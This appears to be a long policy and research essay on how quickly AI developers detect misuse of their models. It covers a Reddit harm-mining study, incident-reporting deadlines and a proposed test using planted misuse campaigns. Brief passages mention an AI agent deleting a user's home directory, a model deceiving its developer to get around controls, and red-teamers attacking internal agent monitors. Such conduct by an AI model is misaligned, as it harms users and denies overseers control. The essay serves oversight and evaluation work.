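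The researchers were also not an independent panel, because they had the DMV data, though they tried to set it aside, and they knew what eventually happened to Cruise. They report no measure of how well several experts would agree. A better test would give experts only the reports available each month and ask them to name the current phase. The researchers could then calculate a kappa for the experts and compare it with 0.062.

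A panel's announcements can also affect the news coverage that feeds the database. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study. If such articles lead journalists to look for more cases, the next count will rise even without an increase in fraud.

### Half a million complaints on Reddit

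*Move Fast and Mend Things* avoids the wait for journalists by going directly to social media. Its researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, picked out roughly 575,000 of them as being about AI harms.

The researchers derived their categories from the posts instead of starting with a list of harms. The model summarised each post and extracted a few short concepts, such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar concepts in batches, reducing 1.6 million to 43,000. Finally, it organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and assigned every post to the ones that fitted.

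Two researchers checked samples at each stage. Of 50 posts that the model had labelled as AI harms, 35 were about AI harms, a precision of 70%. Of 50 posts it had rejected, one was about an AI harm. The researchers report a recall of 97% on this sample, but the model had selected half of the sample and only a tenth of the full collection. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the other 5.1 million posts, it missed about 100,000 posts about AI harms and found about 400,000, so its recall was about 80%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single missed post. The category labels were more reliable, with 89% correct in a sample of 60 posts.

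The researchers also compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks. The categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered eight and missed three. Weapons development, for example, had no category because too few people had posted about it. The researchers also found concerns that the expert list lacked, such as people's grief when a company withdraws a chatbot they have become attached to.

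Keeping only the most common concepts seriously limits early detection, since a new misuse pattern starts out rare. If only a handful of people describe a new scam, it may not be among the top 20,000 concepts, and their posts would then be grouped with 16,000 others under "Financial Fraud, Scams, and Impersonation". Anthropic's Clio has a similar difficulty with rare behaviour, but it can search the conversations of people who would never complain in public.

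### From months to days

The researchers conclude that their method "compresses harm-detection timelines from months to days". Their best evidence comes from posts about grief over withdrawn chatbots, which rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The posts appeared within days of each withdrawal.

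That shows that people complain quickly on Reddit, but OpenAI had announced both changes publicly, so the announcements already indicated when users might be upset. A test of early detection needs a harm that was not already public, and the study doesn't report one. The study, including its appendices, doesn't compare the date of an alarm with the date when an incident database recorded the same harm, a newspaper reported it or a company noticed it. It also sets no alarm threshold, so there is no false alarm rate.

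The analysis was retrospective too. The researchers ran an August 2026 version of the model on 18 months of posts ending in June 2026, and they built the categories from the whole period. In August 2025, there was no category for grief over chatbots that could have shown a spike. They also chose the 1,000 communities by their share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026. This favours communities where such posts had recently become common, so it probably exaggerates how fast complaints grew.

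"Months" is also a doubtful starting point. For deepfakes since 2021, half the reports in the AI Incident Database came within about a day of the incident, so Reddit could hardly be much faster. "Months" may be fair for expert lists of risks, which take a long time to revise.

The method could still become a useful early warning system. The analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, or less than $200 for each month of posts, so a company could afford to repeat it every week. Some of the posts describe harms that a developer would want to know about quickly, such as an AI agent deleting a user's entire home directory. To support the claim about days, the researchers would have to run the system on new posts, record each alarm as it happened, and then see who else noticed and when.

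### Harm without a complaint

Before somebody can report AI misuse, they have to notice the harm, realise that AI was involved, and be willing to talk about it. These conditions hold for some kinds of misuse much more often than for others:

| Misuse | Who might notice | Would they connect it with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | The person shown, if the images reach them | Usually |
| Forged court summonses | Victims, often after paying | Rarely |
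| AI-written malware | The company attacked | Perhaps after an investigation |
| Fake news networks | A few careful readers or researchers | Sometimes |
| Help with a biological weapon | Nobody, until someone uses it | Probably not |

More than 70% of the Reddit posts describe harm to the person writing. User frustration is by far the largest category, at 45% of posts. Sexual deepfakes and other synthetic media account for about 15,000 posts, and AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks for about 2,900. These figures reflect what people notice and want to discuss. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more American than the general population.

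A victim of the forged-summons scam might well post a warning on Reddit. But the researchers told their model to exclude posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool, so it would discard a post that said only "I paid a fake court fine". A developer could search for such posts, but it would first need to suspect that fraudsters were using its chatbot to forge summonses.

People report many problems that automated systems miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services. One reason is that many of the AI services were new, with 46% still in development or preview. They also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 different monitors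 for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for other services.

However, these incidents were mostly technical faults. Among the serious ones, half involved poor performance and more than a third involved failed deployments, while faulty content filters made up 3.8%. Customers have good reason to report a broken service, but a fraudster who asks for a forged summons and gets one has nothing to complain about. We therefore can't use the 38.3% to estimate what share of misuse people would report.

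The study also doesn't show how late the reports were, because its timing figures are for mitigation, the work of resolving an incident. Mitigation took an average of 1.12 units of time for generative AI services and 0.65 for others, with the length of a unit kept confidential. Incidents that monitors detected were resolved faster than those that people reported, partly because the automated alerts often linked to instructions. An AI company could similarly gain usable lead time by attaching a response plan to each kind of misuse alarm. However, 11.0% of the monitors' alerts were false, compared with 6.6% of human reports.

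### Deadlines that start when the company finds out

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, and several laws now set deadlines in days or hours. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. The table adds the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

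| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Becomes aware of the incident | No |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, for companies that signed |
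| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident or the danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred | No, starts in 2027 |

The AI Act's "high-risk" systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate part of the Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

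None of these deadlines limits the detection delay, because the clock does not start until the company knows about the incident. Suppose two developers have the same kind of serious incident:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer finds out | Day 3 | Day 200 |
| Developer reports it | Day 19 | Day 214 |
| Time from finding out to reporting | 16 days | 14 days |
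| Meets a 15-day deadline | No | Yes |

Developer A told the authorities more than six months sooner, but only A broke the rule. This kind of deadline can even discourage a company from looking for misuse, because it must report whatever it finds. Counting the deadline from when the harm occurs would not be a good solution, because a company can't report harm it does not know about. The law would need a separate duty to look for incidents. The EU rules include one, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the AI Act nor the code specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect.

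California's rule for self-driving cars works better because a company usually learns of a collision almost immediately, so the ten-day deadline limits nearly the whole delay from harm to report. When someone misuses a chatbot, most of this delay can occur before the company finds out.

Most misuse would not be reportable. SB 53 covers events such as loss of control over a model or harm from a catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to forged summonses. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether a thousand victims who each lose €200 would count as one serious incident or a thousand small ones. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

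The EU's definition also requires that the harm has already happened, so a report under it always has a negative lead time over the first serious harm. SB 53 requires harm too, with one exception. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

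Mandatory reports could still provide better data on detection delays than anything now public, because the European Commission's template has fields for when an incident began and when the company detected it. But the EU has no duty to publish the reports, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, the Californian and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. Regulators may eventually be able to calculate how long developers take to detect serious incidents, but everyone else still has to rely on news reports and what developers choose to publish.

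## How lead time could be measured on a live AI system

A developer could measure its detection delay by running harmless imitation misuse campaigns on its own service and timing how long its analysts take to find them. It would then know exactly when each campaign began and how many its monitoring missed. Airports and network defenders already test themselves this way. No AI developer appears to have published such a test for misuse by customers, so the protocol below is a proposal and the results in its worked example are invented.

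### Decisions to make before the test

The developer should define onset and alarm in writing before anyone plants a conversation. Onset is the first planted conversation. The alarm is the first entry in the monitoring log that points to the campaign, and it counts only if it disappears when the developer reruns the monitor without the planted conversations. Zheng and colleagues used the same check to exclude chance detections in hospital records.

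The reference event is harder to define because a planted campaign has no victims, so its script has to specify when the first serious harm would have happened. In a scam using forged summonses, the script might put the first payment on day 15, based on how quickly earlier scams made money. Because that date is a guess, the lead time is partly a guess too, but the detection delay is measured. The developer should publish both figures.

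It also has to choose a false alarm rate that its investigators can handle, say two a week for the whole monitor, and then freeze the alarm thresholds. An alarm is false if investigators close it without finding any misuse. Alarms about real misuse are counted separately.

### Planting the campaigns

A separate team writes 40 test campaigns. Half are variations on known misuse, and half have no category in the developer's taxonomy. Half stay below 10 conversations a day, and the others reach 100. Half keep a steady volume, and the others grow from a single account. Each of the eight combinations has five campaigns. Start dates are spread randomly over 180 days, and each campaign runs for 90 days or until the developer bans its accounts, so the test takes 270 days. Analysts know that tests happen, but not when or what they contain.

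The planted accounts need realistic payment details, internet addresses, working hours and writing styles. Otherwise analysts may learn to recognise the test rather than the misuse, much as Fawcett and Provost's program learned that a cell site numbered 0 meant fraud. Each campaign also needs its own accounts and addresses, or finding one campaign could expose several others.

Nobody receives the forged documents. If an answer would be dangerous in itself, as with some biology requests, the service can log the request and withhold the answer. A few referees who know the full list of campaigns let investigators confirm a case and ban the accounts, but step in before anyone calls the police or warns another company. The system automatically records the times of the alarm, the confirmation and the ban, so nobody can adjust them later.

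### What forty campaigns can show

Suppose the test produces these results. The intervals are 95% intervals, calculated by Wilson's method for proportions.

| Measure | Result | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm by day 1 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4–23% |
| Alarm by day 7 | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22–50% |
| Alarm by day 30 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45–74% |
| Alarm by day 90 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |
| Accounts banned before the scripted first harm | 11 of 40 | 28% | 16–43% |
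| Static accuracy: recall on known misuse | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93–96% |

The monitor also raised 77 false alarms in 270 days, or two a week.

The developer could advertise 95% recall despite having banned only about a quarter of the new campaigns in time. The median delay is between 7 and 30 days. The developer can't calculate a mean delay without assigning a figure to the ten misses. It had the full 90 days to detect each campaign that escaped, so right truncation does not distort these shares, and the developer doesn't need survival methods to correct them.

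A test with 40 campaigns gives wide intervals. If the developer repeats the test a year later and detects 30 of 40 campaigns by day 30, up from 24 of 40, the apparent improvement is 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +35. The developer would need about 150 campaigns in each year to have an 80% chance of confirming a real improvement from 60% to 75%. Estimating the detection rate in a single test to within five points either way would take about 370 campaigns.

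Large differences show up even in small samples. Suppose that by day 30 the monitor has found 17 of the 20 familiar campaigns and 7 of the 20 new ones. The intervals are 64–95% and 18–57%, which do not overlap, so the monitor is clearly worse at finding new kinds of misuse. The overall figure of 60% depends on the planting team's choice to split the campaigns evenly between familiar and new. If four in five real campaigns are of the familiar kind, the expected share found by day 30 is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35%, or 75%. The developer should therefore publish the two results separately.

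All these intervals assume 40 independent trials. If the team wrote only ten scripts and ran each one four times, and all four runs of each script had the same result, the test would have only ten independent trials. The interval around 60% would then widen to 31–83%.

### Lessons from airports and network defence

Airports run the most routine version of this test. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then learn whether they caught the fake threat. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied the resulting data in 2005 and concluded that airports should pool many results before judging a screener and use a large, representative library of images. An AI company could copy the method with little effort by adding labelled conversations to its reviewers' queue. But this would test only whether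 reviewers recognise misuse when they see it, not whether the monitor would have flagged it for review.

People also get better at finding planted threats when there are more of them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A company that plants too many campaigns would therefore make its analysts look better than they are. Planted campaigns are probably rare enough in the example, where analysts find less than one a week, among two false alarms and all the real cases.

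Covert tests evaluate the whole checkpoint, because an undercover inspector tries to carry a fake weapon through it. In 2015 ABC News reported that inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy tests are enough to show that detection was very poor, since the confidence interval for the share caught is about 1–12%. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in 2000 that screeners did much worse as tests became more like what a terrorist might try. Similarly, a planted scam that uses an obvious prompt from a single account would make the monitor look better than it is.

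Someone still has to fix the weaknesses that tests find. The same office reported in 2019 that the Transportation Security Administration had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses its covert testers had submitted to a new process for dealing with them. An AI company should log what it changes after each missed campaign, and test that change with a new campaign rather than the old one.

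In computer security, a *red team* attacks an organisation with its permission. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested a large infrastructure operator this way in 2022, and the operator never noticed the intruders, even when they tried to provoke a response. In 2023 a second team went undetected inside a federal agency for about five months, then worked openly with the agency's defenders. This joint work, often called *purple teaming*, helps defenders understand what they missed. In an AI test it should wait until the last campaign ends, because defenders would use lessons from the first few campaigns to detect the rest sooner.

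The closest precedent for timing is a 2024 test in which MITRE attacked eleven managed security services and measured their average time to detect its activity. CrowdStrike advertised an average of four minutes, while Mandiant's median for real intrusions is 14 days. The attacks and victims differ, but much of the gap probably arose because the companies knew a test was under way, though not which attackers MITRE would imitate. An AI developer that announced its test week would likewise measure faster detection than it achieves in normal operation.

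### Replaying old logs

A back-test on frozen copies of old logs takes much less time and effort than a live test because it needs no fake accounts and can replay months of traffic in a few days. The developer can also add simulated campaigns to the logs. With 1,000 of them, the confidence interval around a 60% detection rate would shrink to 57–63%.

Replaying old logs also gives weaker evidence. The known operations in those logs leave out the hardest cases. Simulated operations avoid this problem, but they test the software and not the people. A replay can't show whether a tired reviewer would have closed the case or a manager would have taken a week to approve the ban.

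A developer could combine the two methods, using thousands of simulated campaigns to estimate the delay before the alarm and the 40 live ones to estimate how long people take to confirm an alarm and act on it. The live campaigns would also show whether the simulated delays are realistic. If the median alarm comes on day 5 in the back-test but on day 20 in the live test, the simulated campaigns are probably too easy to detect.

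### Premature alarms and familiar scripts

A company can meet a target for early detection by raising more alarms, so it should always publish the false alarm rate next to the early detection figures. An AMOC curve would show the whole trade-off between early detection and false alarms, although 40 campaigns would give only a rough curve.

A less obvious trick is to class a doubtful alarm as "inconclusive" so that it doesn't count as false, which the written definitions prevent. A manager might also lower the thresholds during the test, but frozen thresholds and secret start dates make this difficult. The date of the ban is a further check, because an alarm that nobody believes doesn't bring the ban forward. Premature alarms therefore shorten the delay without increasing the usable lead time.

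A harder objection to answer is that planted campaigns reflect only what the people who design them can imagine. A team of AI safety researchers will probably invent scams that other AI safety researchers would look for. The developer can recruit fraud investigators and former police officers, or ask several teams that don't share their ideas. It can also keep a list of real operations that outsiders found first, and compare it with the planted campaigns to find kinds of misuse the planting team didn't think of.

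The planted campaigns are still not a random sample of future misuse, because nobody can draw one. The results may also be too high or too low. For example, professional testers may hide better than ordinary fraudsters, who reuse stolen prompts and forget to change their internet addresses. It seems safest to treat the figures as a test of whether the monitor can find particular kinds of campaign, not as an estimate of how much real misuse it finds.

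### Secrecy and privacy

A fraudster who reads that a company finds 35% of new campaigns within seven days might change accounts on day six, though many fraudsters already change accounts often. An average over 40 varied campaigns gives them little guidance about any particular scam. A breakdown by type of scam would help them more, for example by showing that the monitor had never found a romance scam in under a month. The developer could publish the totals and give the breakdown only to assessors.

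Homeland Security's inspectors similarly classify the detailed results of airport tests and publish short summaries. The figure of 67 out of 70 became public through a leak, and the department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration within hours. The reassignment may have been justified, but it also explains why an executive might prefer not to run the test.

Loss of privacy is a more lasting problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in a brief on biological misuse that it is hard to detect abusive patterns accurately without violating users' privacy or flagging harmless research. Planted conversations contain no private data, but looking for them means searching real users' conversations too. If analysts read 20 conversations for each false alarm, two false alarms a week would mean reading about 2,100 innocent conversations a year.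 Twenty false alarms a week would mean reading about 21,000.

The time that extra reading would save depends on the pattern. For the pattern that added five conversations a day to a stream of ten, allowing ten times as many false alarms saves only about two days, which hardly justifies reading the conversations of 19,000 more people. For a pattern that supplies a tenth as much evidence each day, it saves about 21 days, so the decision is harder. A developer should therefore report how many innocent conversations its staff read alongside its detection delays. Minimum cluster sizes set to protect privacy also delay detection, and a planted test could measure by how much in practice.

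The test cannot be used on models that people download and run on their own hardware, because the developer has no logs of their use. If fraudsters move from a monitored service to a downloaded model, the service may look better while the number of victims stays the same. The only remaining sources are police reports, victims' complaints and analysis of captured malware, which mostly arrive after the harm.

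### Who could check the numbers

A developer that designs, runs and marks its own test has many chances to make the result look better. An outside assessor could hold the sealed list of campaigns, read the monitoring log directly and plant a few campaigns that nobody at the company knows about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving assessors access comparable to an employee's. It warns that companies may commission one-off reviews mainly when they expect good results, and that a predictable schedule gives staff time to prepare. Both problems apply to planted campaigns, so the company should commit to publishing the result before it knows what the result is.

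A reviewer would need more than access to documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer with that kind of access could check the arithmetic in a table of delays but could not tell whether someone had warned the analysts.

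Deeper access now exists. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and in November OpenAI announced four embedded assessors. Their remits, however, are mostly about whether the models themselves misbehave:

| Assessor | Host | Announced work | Monitoring of customers' misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Possible, but none announced |
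| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models and their safeguards, assessing alignment | Possibly, under "safeguards" |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | No |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring training runs from inside the model | No |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in a large training run; a test of monitors | Apparently not |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No |

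The entries for Anthropic come from its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). For OpenAI, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", which excludes use by customers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe equally narrow tasks. Accenture's work on safeguards is closest to misuse monitoring, but testing whether a safeguard blocks a request doesn't measure how long analysts take to notice a campaign.

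The assessors have relevant experience. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the monitors for Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. They also want assessors to check whether staff review and escalate the flags that such monitors raise. A planted misuse campaign tests the same process with a fraudulent customer in place of a misbehaving agent, so it would need people who understand fraud as well as AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

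Confidentiality would limit what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Redaction would be less of a problem for a misuse test, because the shares found by days 1, 7, 30 and 90 reveal little on their own. The company could redact the scripts and still publish those four numbers, and METR could confirm that they match the log. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a gap that fraudsters could exploit, as long as it has a fixed end.

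Public authorities could also require such checks. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. But the law is about catastrophic risks, so an auditor would have little reason to measure how long it took to discover a forged summons.

Most of the current pilots are too short for this test. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, less than half of the 90 days needed to follow a single campaign. Apollo Research has four months, which would leave about 30 days to start all the campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement, so METR could run the full 270-day test there if the two organisations agreed to include misuse by customers.
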